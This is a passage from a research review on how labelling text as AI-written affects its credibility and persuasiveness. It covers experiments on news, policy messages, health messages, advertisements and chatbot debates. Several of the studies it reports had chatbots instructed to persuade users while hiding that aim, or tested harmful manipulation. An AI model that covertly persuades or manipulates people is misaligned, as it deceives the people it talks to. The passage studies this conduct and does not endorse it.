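Across all the treated groups, people ended 13.64 points below those on the waiting list. A label that halved the benefit of treatment could therefore have gone undetected. Hlynsson and colleagues treated differences of up to 3.32 points between the two actual authors as too small to matter, and the intervals for both author and label extend past that limit in both directions. The researchers accept that their results leave the question open.

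The results are also harder to interpret because the labels only partly changed participants' beliefs about who wrote the feedback. People who saw a human label on AI feedback still leaned towards thinking that an AI had written it, perhaps because of its style. Across both kinds of feedback, the human label moved the average belief by only 20 points out of 100. Participants answered this question after treatment, so their progress could have influenced their guesses. Beliefs can affect how well treatment for this disorder works. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial in which patients who took the drug escitalopram believing it was an active placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what it was.

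Perhaps the main difficulty is that the feedback itself had no detectable benefit. People who received it ended 0.96 points higher on the anxiety scale than those who took the course without it, with an interval from −4.69 to 6.60. That comparison is imprecise, since only 20 of the 44 people without feedback completed the final questionnaire. But if the course produced nearly all of the improvement, a label on the feedback could hardly have changed people's symptoms, however much it affected their opinion of the feedback.

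## AI labels on persuasive messages and news

An AI label might matter more on news and political messages than on personal advice, because readers can rarely check a claim such as "a basic income would end poverty" against their own experience. Several experiments have compared such messages with and without a label, and some measured whether they changed readers' minds.

### A news article about basic income

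*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* reports an experiment that Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt ran in mid-2024. They showed 3,861 British adults a short article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The others saw no label. Participants came from a panel recruited through randomly chosen addresses, so they represent the public better than the online volunteers in most such experiments.

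The label had these effects, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| Question | Scale | Effect of the AI label | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the article's accuracy | 1 to 5 | −0.16 | −0.23 to −0.09 |
| Interest in learning more about basic income | 1 to 4 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.03 |
| Likelihood of supporting a basic income | 1 to 5 | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 |
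| Concern about misinformation in online news | 1 to 5 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.07 |

The drop in confidence is about 4% of the scale's range, equivalent to one reader in six choosing the next answer down and the rest not changing their answers.

Wang and colleagues had some participants read an article that gave only the benefits of a basic income, and others a version that also gave the drawbacks. Without an AI label, the one-sided version produced 0.30 points more support than the balanced one. With the label the gap was 0.31, so the one-sided case seems to have worked just as well when readers thought an AI had made it, though the estimate is imprecise and the label could have removed up to about half of that advantage. The researchers didn't ask about support before people read the article, so they couldn't measure how far it persuaded anyone.

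People also saw the label only after reading the arguments. A label above the headline might have made them read more sceptically.

Before seeing the article, a randomly chosen half of the participants read a short introduction to generative AI, which mentioned that news organisations had begun to use it. The label lowered confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.08 points among these people and by 0.24 among the rest, although the researchers had expected the introduction to make the label more damaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that the introduction made AI seem more normal. Just over half of those who read it said they had heard at most a small amount about generative AI, or weren't sure. If much of the penalty came from unfamiliarity, the penalty may well have shrunk since 2024.

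Readers may also take a label to mean more than it does. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made people doubt headlines even when they were true or written by a person. They attribute this to readers assuming that AI had done all the writing. A newspaper that labels an article because AI tidied up the reporter's draft could therefore lose credibility, even if AI did nothing else.

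### Policy messages with an expert AI's label

The policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, also from mid-2024, measured how far people's opinions moved, which the British study did not. GPT-4o wrote a message of about 100 words on each of four issues, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. The researchers chose issues on which few people have firm views, so that the messages would have a good chance of changing opinions. The AI label attributed the message to "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and the human label to a policy expert with the same training.

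The labels made no significant difference to support, which rose by an average of 9.4 points out of 100 with the AI label, 9.4 with no label, and 10.7 with the human label.

Unlike the British readers, these Americans didn't rate the text as detectably less accurate when it was labelled as AI. They rated its accuracy 63.5 out of 100 with the label and 63.9 without one. The published standard errors imply an interval for this difference of about −2.7 to 2.0 points. A drop as large as the British one would be about 4 points on this scale, so the two results probably differ. The word "expert" may have prevented a drop in the rating. The American participants were also more used to AI, as more than 80% had tried a chatbot.

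Gallegos and colleagues report that 94.6% of the AI-label group and 89.3% of the human-label group believed the label they saw, which is a separate question from whether their opinions changed. These figures are probably too high. According to the questionnaire in the preprint, people were also counted as believing the label if they hadn't wondered about the author before the researchers asked. Someone could therefore be counted even if, once asked, they thought the label was wrong.

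Excluding people who failed the check made little difference to the comparison with no label. It widened the gap between the AI and human labels from 1.0 to 1.8 points in favour of the human expert, and the wider gap was just short of statistical significance. That gap needs caution, because people who disbelieve an AI label may differ from those who disbelieve a human one, and excluding them can make the groups less alike.

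### Health messages and personality-matched advertisements

*The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023) tested 30 anti-vaping messages on 142 people aged 18 to 24. The language model Bloom had produced 15 of the messages, and the other 15 were tweets by people. Of the participants, 72 saw no labels and 70 saw an accurate label on every message. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each message discouraged them from vaping.

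The AI's messages averaged 4.31 without labels and 4.23 with them, and the tweets averaged 4.18 and 4.21. Neither change was significant on its own, but the drop in the AI's lead over the tweets, from 0.13 to 0.02, was. The labels seem to have removed the AI's small advantage, perhaps partly because people saw both kinds of message side by side. The interval for the label's effect on the AI's messages runs from about −0.27 to 0.11, so the effect could be a modest penalty or a very small gain.

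Participants also ranked all 30 messages from best to worst, and the labels made no significant difference to the rankings. In a second study, the labels' effect on ratings depended on how negatively people already felt about AI. Those with moderately negative views preferred the AI's messages less strongly when they could see the labels.

These ratings record how people thought a message affected them. They are a closer measure of persuasion than ratings of style would be, but the researchers did not check whether participants' views of vaping had changed. Lim and Schmälzle also describe a 2023 study of vaccination messages by Karinshak and colleagues, in which the penalty was clearer. People rated messages as less effective when they carried an AI label than when they had no label or carried the name of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.

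Advertisers can also use AI to match a message to its reader's personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write iPhone advertisements in pairs, such as one for outgoing people and one for reserved people. In one experiment, 471 participants indicated which advertisement in each pair they found more effective before filling in a personality questionnaire. A baseline group learned nothing about the author, a second group learned that GPT-3 had written the advertisements, and a third also learned that it had aimed them at different personalities.

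Across the three groups, people tended to prefer the advertisement that matched their openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, though not their agreeableness. This tendency did not differ detectably between the groups, so telling people about the AI, and even about the tailoring, didn't remove the benefit of matching. (With about 157 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction.)

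The result doesn't show that the label was harmless. Matz and colleagues measured only preferences between two AI-written texts, so a penalty that affected both equally would not show up. For example, if the label lowered someone's ratings of two advertisements from 7 and 5 out of 10 to 6 and 4, the person would still prefer the first by 2 points.

### Conversations in which the label stays in view

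Readers may glance at a label only once, but people talking with a chatbot can see its label throughout the conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in such conversations with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Participants exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence, and not to admit that it was trying to.

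One group saw no label. Another saw a card explaining that they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person, which stayed up for at least ten seconds, and then a banner with a similar message above and below the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 with it. The researchers' statistical model put the difference at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That interval falls well within the 3.7 points they had decided in advance to treat as practically no effect, which is evidence that the label did very little. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

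Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards. But they learned almost nothing new from it, since 98% or 99% of every group, including the unlabelled one, said that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% remembered a label they had never seen. The experiment therefore tests the effect of reminding people that they are talking to an AI. We can't tell from it what happens when people learn from a label that an apparently human correspondent is an AI.

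Two other experiments come closer to that situation, but they compared an AI label with a human or supposedly human one, and neither included the same debate without a label. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence in the beliefs fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the others, with no significant difference between the labels. In later comments, 45% of the "expert" group clearly took the expert for a human and 21% suspected an AI. The rest did not say enough to tell.

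*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people thought it was an AI than when they thought it was a person. The 554 participants had negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and those in the two debate groups argued with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when people thought they were talking to an AI, and by 12.9 when they thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less threatened by a machine. Instead, participants found the chatbot less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom and self-image when they thought it was an AI. In Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments, by contrast, people felt less judged by an AI.

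The 5.9-point gap may be an overestimate, however. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, because they doubted that their partner was human. The people who remained may have been easier to persuade. If the excluded people had changed their minds only as much as the AI-label group did, including them would reduce the gap to about 4 points. If they hadn't changed their minds at all, it would fall to 1.7. The human label also came with a detailed backstory and delays that imitated a person, so the groups differed in more than the label.

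Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health matters more to people personally and because people have become warier of AI. Both explanations are plausible, but the more elaborate deception or the exclusions may also have produced much of the difference. Without an unlabelled debate for comparison, it is also unclear whether the AI label made the chatbot less persuasive or the human label made it more persuasive.

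### How credibility can fall without reducing persuasion

The AI label made the British article less credible to readers but did not detectably reduce their support for the policy. One explanation is that people can accept an argument while doubting its author, as Böhm and colleagues found with advice. A reader may distrust ChatGPT and still accept that people with more money will spend more in local shops.

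If so, a label should weaken good arguments less than bad ones. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of research on health communication, describes evidence for this from studies by Ji and Zhang. An "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Wang and colleagues' study can't test this explanation because it varied whether an article was one-sided, not how good its arguments were. Neither can Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, which gave everyone who read about a policy the same message.

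People might also forget the label and remember the argument. This is unlikely to explain the British result, because participants rated the article's accuracy and their support for the policy within a few questions of each other. Over longer periods, though, a reader who discounted a claim because of its label may repeat it after forgetting where it came from. None of the experiments with an unlabelled group described here tested this by asking about the belief and the label again weeks later.

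Disbelief in the label is a weaker explanation. People who don't believe that an AI wrote an article have no reason to rate it as less accurate, so disbelief should keep the label from reducing credibility as well as persuasion. Wang and colleagues did not ask whether people noticed or believed the label, but the drop in confidence shows that some noticed it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on source labels and faulty reasoning in comments, 86.4% of people correctly identified an AI label, and people trusted AI-labelled comments less than human-labelled ones. Gallegos and colleagues can test for disbelief, but only with their lenient check. In the chatbot experiment, nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI, so neither disbelief nor forgetting explains its result well.

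The vaping and advertisement experiments can't separate these explanations, because neither measured both credibility and changes in belief. The same problem affects a study described by Noels and colleagues, in which people judged arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one.

It is also possible that persuasion does fall, but by too little for these experiments to detect. Suppose that persuasion is proportional to perceived accuracy, and that a label lowers accuracy from 64 to 60 out of 100, a drop similar in size to the British one. A message that would have moved opinion by 9.4 points would then move it by

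$$9.4 \times \frac{60}{64} \approx 8.8 \text{ points}$$

The label would reduce the message's effect by only 0.6 points. An experiment like that of Gallegos and colleagues would need about 10,000 people in each group to detect this reliably, but theirs had just over 500. Credibility and persuasion may therefore be more closely linked than the results suggest.

### What disclosure law requires

According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and requires chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* reports that the Act also requires organisations to label any AI-generated or manipulated content they publish, and that two similar US bills from 2023 did not pass.

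Such labels can help people know what they are reading, but the experiments give little reason to expect them to protect people from persuasion. The British result also suggests that a label can lower confidence in accurate reporting.

A warning about the chatbot's purpose had a much larger effect than the AI label alone. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same card with added text explaining that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this aim. The text also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the instructions. This group moved by only 6.3 points, about half as far as those who saw just the AI label. They also found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more in their heads. The experiment can't show which part of the warning mattered, and the warning's effect might fade once people had seen it many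 times.

Matz and colleagues also disclosed a purpose when they told people that GPT-3 had tailored its advertisements to different personalities, and they detected no loss of the matching effect. But people already know that an advertisement is meant to sell them something, whereas the chatbot's aim was hidden. A warning about that aim works only if the campaign behind the chatbot honestly describes the chatbot's instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

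## Why an AI label raises acceptance in some tasks and lowers it in others

An AI label made British readers less confident in a news article, barely changed how persuasive American policy messages were, and made a message of support more calming than the same message from a coworker. Researchers explain such differences by what people expect of machines, but some of their explanations predict that an AI label makes generic feedback more convincing, while others predict the opposite.

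### Two beliefs about machines

Many people assume machines are objective and exact. When they judge an output by this assumption instead of by its content, they are using the machine heuristic. Mitrevska and colleagues describe the theory behind it, the MAIN model, in which a sign that a machine made something reminds readers of what they already believe about machines, and they apply that belief before examining the output. Someone who thinks a computer has no reason to flatter them might accept "you have more ability than you use" from an AI but dismiss it from a career coach who is selling a course.

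The machine heuristic predicts that an AI label raises acceptance of generic feedback. The gain should be largest for statements that sound like measurements, such as "you are more organised than most people", and smaller for statements about hidden feelings.

People may also believe that machines miss what is unique about a person. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to an AI that identifies skin cancer more accurately, because they feel that medical decisions depend on their own circumstances. If people believe this, an AI label should lower their acceptance of generic personality feedback, since a personality description is supposed to capture an individual. The Norwegian readers' complaints that ChatGPT's labelled mental health advice was too general fit this prediction quite well.

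The same reader can hold both beliefs. Suppose that an AI label makes a description seem 0.5 points more objective and 0.3 points less personal. If each point of objectivity adds 0.4 to the reader's acceptance and each point of personalisation adds 0.6, the label effect is

$$0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.02$$

If a label has opposing effects that cancel out, a researcher who measured only acceptance would conclude that readers ignored the label. The experiments that named a computer as the source found no clear difference, which could be because such effects cancelled out or because readers didn't care about the source. Asking participants how objective and how personal they found the description would help to distinguish these explanations.

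### When people prefer AI to humans

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people prefer AI to a human when AI seems more capable at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personalisation, and prefer the human otherwise. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and working out a painting's period as examples of tasks that meet both conditions.

A meta-analysis covered 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seems in each context and how much the context calls for personalisation. Where AI seemed more capable than humans and personalisation seemed unnecessary, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Elsewhere they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). All these results compare AI with humans, so they don't show whether an AI label raises or lowers acceptance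 compared with no label.

In a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues divided the contexts at the median rating for each condition. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI:

| How capable AI seems | Need for personalisation | Preference for AI (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Low | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| More | High | −0.36 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
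| Less | High | −0.40 | −0.59 to −0.22 |
| Less | Low | −0.70 | −0.99 to −0.41 |

When AI seemed more capable, people responded to it much less favourably if the task had a high need for personalisation. When AI seemed less capable, people were if anything more averse to it if the task didn't need personalisation. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, when the researchers removed eight outliers from their main analysis (−0.36 with a high need and −0.47 with a low one). This is consistent with their account, which requires only that people favour AI when it seems more capable and the task doesn't need personalisation. But it counts against the simpler idea that a need for personalisation always makes people less willing to accept AI.

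The effects also vary widely around the averages. In the contexts that favoured AI, the researchers expected 80% of true effects to lie between −0.26 and 0.66. If those effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer the human in about 28% of the contexts where the account predicts that they prefer AI. Because nobody randomly assigned tasks to be personal or impersonal, some other difference between the tasks could explain the result. Qin and colleagues checked two candidates, how analytical and how emotional the tasks were. None of the combinations they tried identified the contexts where people significantly preferred AI, which gives their account some support.

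The preference for AI was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body, and in attitudes than in behaviour. It was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, and in studies where each participant encountered only one source. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. A written profile comes from an algorithm without a body, so any gain from its label should be relatively small, particularly if the researcher measures how people use the profile.

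The finding about robots needs caution. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations. In its detailed results, *Descriptive Statistics*, that preference was 0.83 over robots and between 0.17 and 0.24 over algorithms, assistants and other systems, but only 13 of the 440 results concerned robots. Both meta-analyses could still be right if people like robots for tasks that suit machines and dislike them for others.

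### Why generic feedback is a hard case

Generic feedback seems personal, but it would suit almost anyone. The reader doesn't know this, and probably thinks that describing a personality takes close attention to the person. Qin's account depends on what people *think* a task needs, so it implies that they prefer a human for personality descriptions.

Rutledge's students had less confidence in a computer than in a psychologist, so the nearest row of the table is the one where AI seems less capable and the need for personalisation is high. That row gives a rough prediction of −0.40, which is just outside the range of the combined estimate from the experiments by Orpen and Jamotte and by Danis (−0.35 to 0.42). The combined estimate is crude, but it gives no sign of a loss as large as the account would suggest.

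The reason may be that readers judge a description after they have seen it. Someone who doubts that an AI could understand them can read a generic statement, such as that they have worries they tell nobody about, and decide that the AI has understood them after all, because the statement seems to show the insight they expected a machine to lack. Something similar may have happened in Raveendhran and Foulk's experiment, where a chatbot's empathy exceeded people's expectations by more when they thought it was an AI than when they thought it was human.

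If so, an AI label should discourage people from asking for a personality profile more than it lowers their ratings of one they have read. Researchers could test this by asking one group to choose between an AI's profile and a psychologist's, and asking another group to rate the same generic profile, labelled as written by either an AI or a psychologist.

Zehnle's data offer a weak test of whether people penalise AI because they believe it misses what is unique about them. The penalty was 0.13 in studies where the AI recognised the person's uniqueness and 0.24 in studies where it did not. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is well within what chance could produce.

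### Advice from algorithms and the effect of seeing errors

Two well-known papers on advice seem to contradict each other. In six experiments, Logg and colleagues found that lay people relied more on an algorithm's advice than on a person's, a pattern they call algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated numbers from something they had seen, and forecast how popular songs would be and how attracted people would be to one another.

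Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Their participants decided whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's predictions or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

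Seeing an algorithm make mistakes explains part of the disagreement, because Logg's participants had not seen theirs make any, but it can't explain all of it. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cites experiments by Önkal and colleagues and by Promberger and Baron in which people gave more weight to forecasts from experts than from algorithms. He describes aversion as especially strong after people see an algorithm err, but doesn't limit it to those cases.

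Acceptance also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded less favourably to AI than to human experts, by 0.27 standard deviations, but about equally to AI and non-experts (a difference of 0.01 in AI's favour). An algorithm can therefore seem more popular in a study that compares it with ordinary people than in one that compares it with specialists, even if people feel the same way about it in both.

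Generic feedback gives readers few chances to catch an error. If an algorithm predicts that a student will score 90 and the student scores 70, everyone can see the mistake, but readers have no similar way to check a statement that someone is sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. The loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues describe should therefore happen less often with vague descriptions than with specific ones, such as a claim that the reader has changed jobs twice in five years. An AI that makes specific, mostly correct claims could be trusted less than one that makes only vague ones.

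Other findings from Logg's experiments suggest that an AI label would raise acceptance less for personality descriptions. Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. People reading a profile of their own personality already have a view of it, and most would consider themselves the leading expert on the subject.

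According to a Boston University summary of the paper by Logg and colleagues, other researchers have suggested that people welcome algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. If so, an AI label would lower acceptance of generic feedback. But this idea doesn't explain the Norwegian result well, because those participants were judging answers to other people's questions and still recommended ChatGPT's less often when they saw the labels.

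### What people expect from an AI

A label can also change people's experience by raising their expectations, much as a sugar pill can relieve pain in someone who believes it is medicine. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 369 people solving word puzzles. A third heard that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty to help them, another third heard that the AI would respond to their errors, and the rest heard that they would get no support. In reality, nobody got help, and the difficulty was the same for everyone.

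Both descriptions of an AI raised people's expectations, but the groups' error rates did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 100 people did the puzzles with and without the supposed AI. They believed they had performed better with it, but again their error rates did not differ significantly. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this doesn't show that optimism helped them, because people who are good at puzzles have good reason to expect to do well.

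Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to raise some participants' expectations of an AI system and lower others'. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Participants made 200 decisions with the AI supposedly adapting the pace of the task to their stress and 200 with it supposedly switched off. Half had read that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and the other half that it worsened performance, increased stress, and was unreliable and risky.

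Participants expected to do better with the AI whichever description they had read, and they still believed in its benefits afterwards. On average, they performed better when they thought the AI was on. Kloft and colleagues call this only a descriptive difference, but their statistical model of the decisions indicated that people took in information faster. The evidence that a sham AI improves performance is therefore mixed, but there is more consistent evidence that it improves people's opinion of how they performed.

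Surprisingly, the negative description did not change people's expectations. The experiment had 31 people in one group and 33 in the other, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more between the descriptions, and could have missed a moderate effect. An online replication with 95 people also found no change, which makes a large effect less likely.

These results suggest that an AI label would increase acceptance of generic feedback. A reader who expects an insightful analysis may search their memory for examples that match it, and will usually find some. Acceptance of a description is also self-reported, and the placebo effects were clearest in self-reports. However, participants compared an AI's help with an explicit statement that they had no help, rather than with no information about the source. People may also feel differently about an AI that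 assists them than about one that assesses them.

In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to personal feedback. They gave 42 students a practice job interview and a few days later showed them ratings and suggestions that had supposedly come from an AI. Researchers had in fact scored the interviews by hand and picked the suggestions from a prepared list. Half of the students read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts. The others read that Meta had built an advanced model and trained it on 63 million news articles.

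Students who believed the model was advanced agreed more with its suggestions. Based on the published rankings, a randomly chosen student from this group would agree more than one from the other group about 69% of the time. Students who believed the model was advanced also moved their ratings of their interviews towards the system's more often, and said they were more willing to apply its suggestions. However, trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

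This randomized experiment supports the part of Qin's account that concerns capability. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, also lists capability among the AI characteristics that influence acceptance. But the experiment's two descriptions differed in the developer's reputation as well as in the technology, so some students may have been deferring to Meta. The experiment also had no human label and no unlabelled group.

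The description mattered here but not in the letter task. One possible reason is that Chu's students had to pass a quiz on it before continuing. Another is that they had to judge whether feedback was right, and a model's background is useful evidence for that, while people trying to spot a letter could rely on how the task felt.

### How nearby content and the topic change the effect

The effect of an AI label can depend on what surrounds it. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who presented identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by people, as the work of either a human or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. In a mixed set, readers may wonder why a host used AI when others didn't, but they have no reason to single anyone out when every profile has the same origin.

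Both meta-analyses fit this result. Zehnle and colleagues found a penalty of 0.38 standard deviations when the same people responded to both AI and humans, compared with 0.19 when each person responded to only one. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI when each person responded to only one. Logg's experiments are an exception because algorithm appreciation persisted whether people saw algorithmic and human advice together or separately. Someone who receives a single personality profile has nothing to compare it with, so an AI label should reduce acceptance less there than on a dating site where only some profiles carry one.

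The effect of an AI label may also depend on how much the topic interests people. *When It Matters to You* (Akın, Cemalcılar and Baruh, 2026) reports an experiment in which 78 people rated predictions about trivia attributed to an AI algorithm, to previous participants or to no source. They rated the algorithm as the most accurate, but only on subjects that interested them more. A full answer requires all three conditions, and few experiments include them.

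If the finding extended to personality descriptions, an AI label should raise acceptance of generic feedback compared with no label. But the experiment used trivia questions, which have right answers, and a machine's reputation for exactness should help it most there. The experiment was also small, and the advantage appeared in only some of the questions, so it is more likely to be a chance result than if it had appeared in all of them. The experiment needs repeating with more people and with personality descriptions of the participants.

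Creative writing is at the other extreme. In sixteen online experiments, researchers gave Americans poems and stories by ChatGPT and attributed them either to an AI or to a person. The AI label usually lowered ratings. Readers who had just learned about AI's impressive intellectual or emotional abilities marked down the AI-labelled writing about as much as other readers did. Asking people to judge objective quality and coherence instead of artistry didn't detectably reduce the effect either.

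Capability alone does not easily explain these results. In several of the experiments, differences in the writing's perceived authenticity and effort statistically accounted for the penalty. People may value a poem partly because somebody meant it. They have less reason to care whether anybody meant a personality profile, as long as it is accurate, so the penalty for creative writing probably applies only in part to profiles. All the comparisons were with human authors. In one experiment, the label had no detectable effect on whether readers would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece.

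### Whether growing use of AI has changed the effect

Hundreds of millions of people have started using chatbots since late 2022, and their reactions to AI labels may have changed as a result. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion had been shrinking before then. Negative numbers in this table mean that people responded less favourably to AI than to humans:

| Period | All responses | Judgements of performance or competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
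|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010 to 2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 to 2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

By the last period, people on average no longer judged AI less competent than humans, though they still felt and acted somewhat less favourably towards it. The trend could partly reflect changes in what researchers studied, since an experiment on film recommendations will tend to find less aversion than one on criminal sentencing. The earliest figures also come from only 14 results.

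Neither meta-analysis can show what has happened since ChatGPT became popular. Zehnle's includes publications up to 2023 and Qin's up to 2022, so most of the experiments must have taken place before then.

Newer experiments show no clear trend. Compared with no label, an AI label lowered confidence in the British news article in 2024 and made almost no difference to a chatbot's persuasiveness in 2026. These results are hard to compare because the news experiment measured credibility and the chatbot experiment measured persuasion, and nearly everyone in the chatbot experiment already knew they were talking to an AI. AI labels still lowered acceptance relative to human labels in some 2026 experiments, including the debates about vaccines and the second experiment on relationship advice.

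Experience with AI could raise or lower acceptance. Familiarity may reduce suspicion, as the introduction to generative AI seemed to do in the British experiment. But regular users also see chatbots make mistakes, and if Dietvorst and colleagues are right, they will lose more confidence in an AI than they would in a person who made the same mistakes. Models have also become more capable, which should raise acceptance in tasks where people can recognise a good answer.

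To measure the change, researchers would need to repeat one experiment every year or two with the same texts, the same labels and a similar sample. They should also ask the unlabelled group each time who or what they thought wrote the texts, to separate growing trust in AI from a growing assumption that unlabelled text is written by AI.

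## How to isolate the effect of the label in an experiment

An experiment isolates the effect of an AI label by changing only what readers learn about the source. The largest recent evaluations of AI persuasion had other aims, so they either hid the source or gave everyone much the same information about it. Yet Noels and colleagues list disclosure of AI authorship among five factors that influence how persuasive a system is, along with the model's capability, its instructions, whether it can hold a conversation, and how it personalises its arguments.

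### What persuasion evaluations tell participants

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite debaters, professional canvassers and members of the public. Participants were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The AI systems moved opinions on policy 4.6 points further out of 100 than the elite debaters did (about 12.9 points, compared with 8.3).

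This result applies to a campaign that hides its use of AI, and the experiments don't show what would happen if the AI were labelled. A label would have to cut the AI's effect by more than a third to erase its lead over the debaters. In the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the largest loss within the confidence interval for the AI label was less than a fifth of the effect without a label. The AI would probably keep some of its lead, although Gallegos and colleagues tested short messages, not conversations.

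Participants can also guess the source of an unlabelled message. The AI systems replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, and it became 4.2 points less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the drop to the AI making fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Their other evidence supports this, but the restriction also made the AI seem more human. If seeming human makes someone more persuasive, losing those claims reduced the AI's persuasiveness by more than 4.2 points.

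Hackenburg and colleagues chose not to ask participants whether they thought their partner was an AI. Most took part in several conversations, and the question could have affected the later ones.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experiment with 76,977 people in the UK, every participant read on the consent form that they might talk to an AI. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its persuasive strategy and its use of personal information, and they could compare these fairly because everyone had read the same form. For example, models instructed to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to persuade. But the experiment can't show whether the notice itself made people easier or harder to persuade, because it had no comparison group without the notice.

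Google DeepMind's tests in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) changed several things at once. The 10,101 participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. In the investment and supplement tests, they believed they were trying out a new AI platform. About two thirds discussed the choice with a chatbot that argued for one side, and the rest read one-sided information cards. The cards supposedly summarised search results on policy, analysts' views on investments, and focus-group reviews of supplements. The chatbot and the cards therefore differed in content, named source and whether people could reply.

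In the supplement test, a chatbot with no explicit instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. The researchers suggest that the focus-group reviews may have been unusually appealing. They could check this by showing some participants the same cards under an AI's name. Without that comparison, the tests can estimate the difference in influence between a chatbot and other information, but not how much of it comes from the source.

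### Crossing content with label

A researcher who wants to know whether an AI label makes a personality description more convincing needs to control both the description and the label. All participants could answer a personality questionnaire and read one description a week later. The researcher would prepare three kinds:

| Description | How the researcher prepares it | What the label effect would show |
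|---|---|---|
| Generic | Uses statements that fit most people | Whether the label makes people accept vague feedback more readily |
| Genuine | Turns the person's own answers into statements | Whether the label makes people accept correct feedback more readily |
| Another person's | Uses the genuine profile of someone with very different answers | Whether the label makes people accept incorrect feedback more readily |

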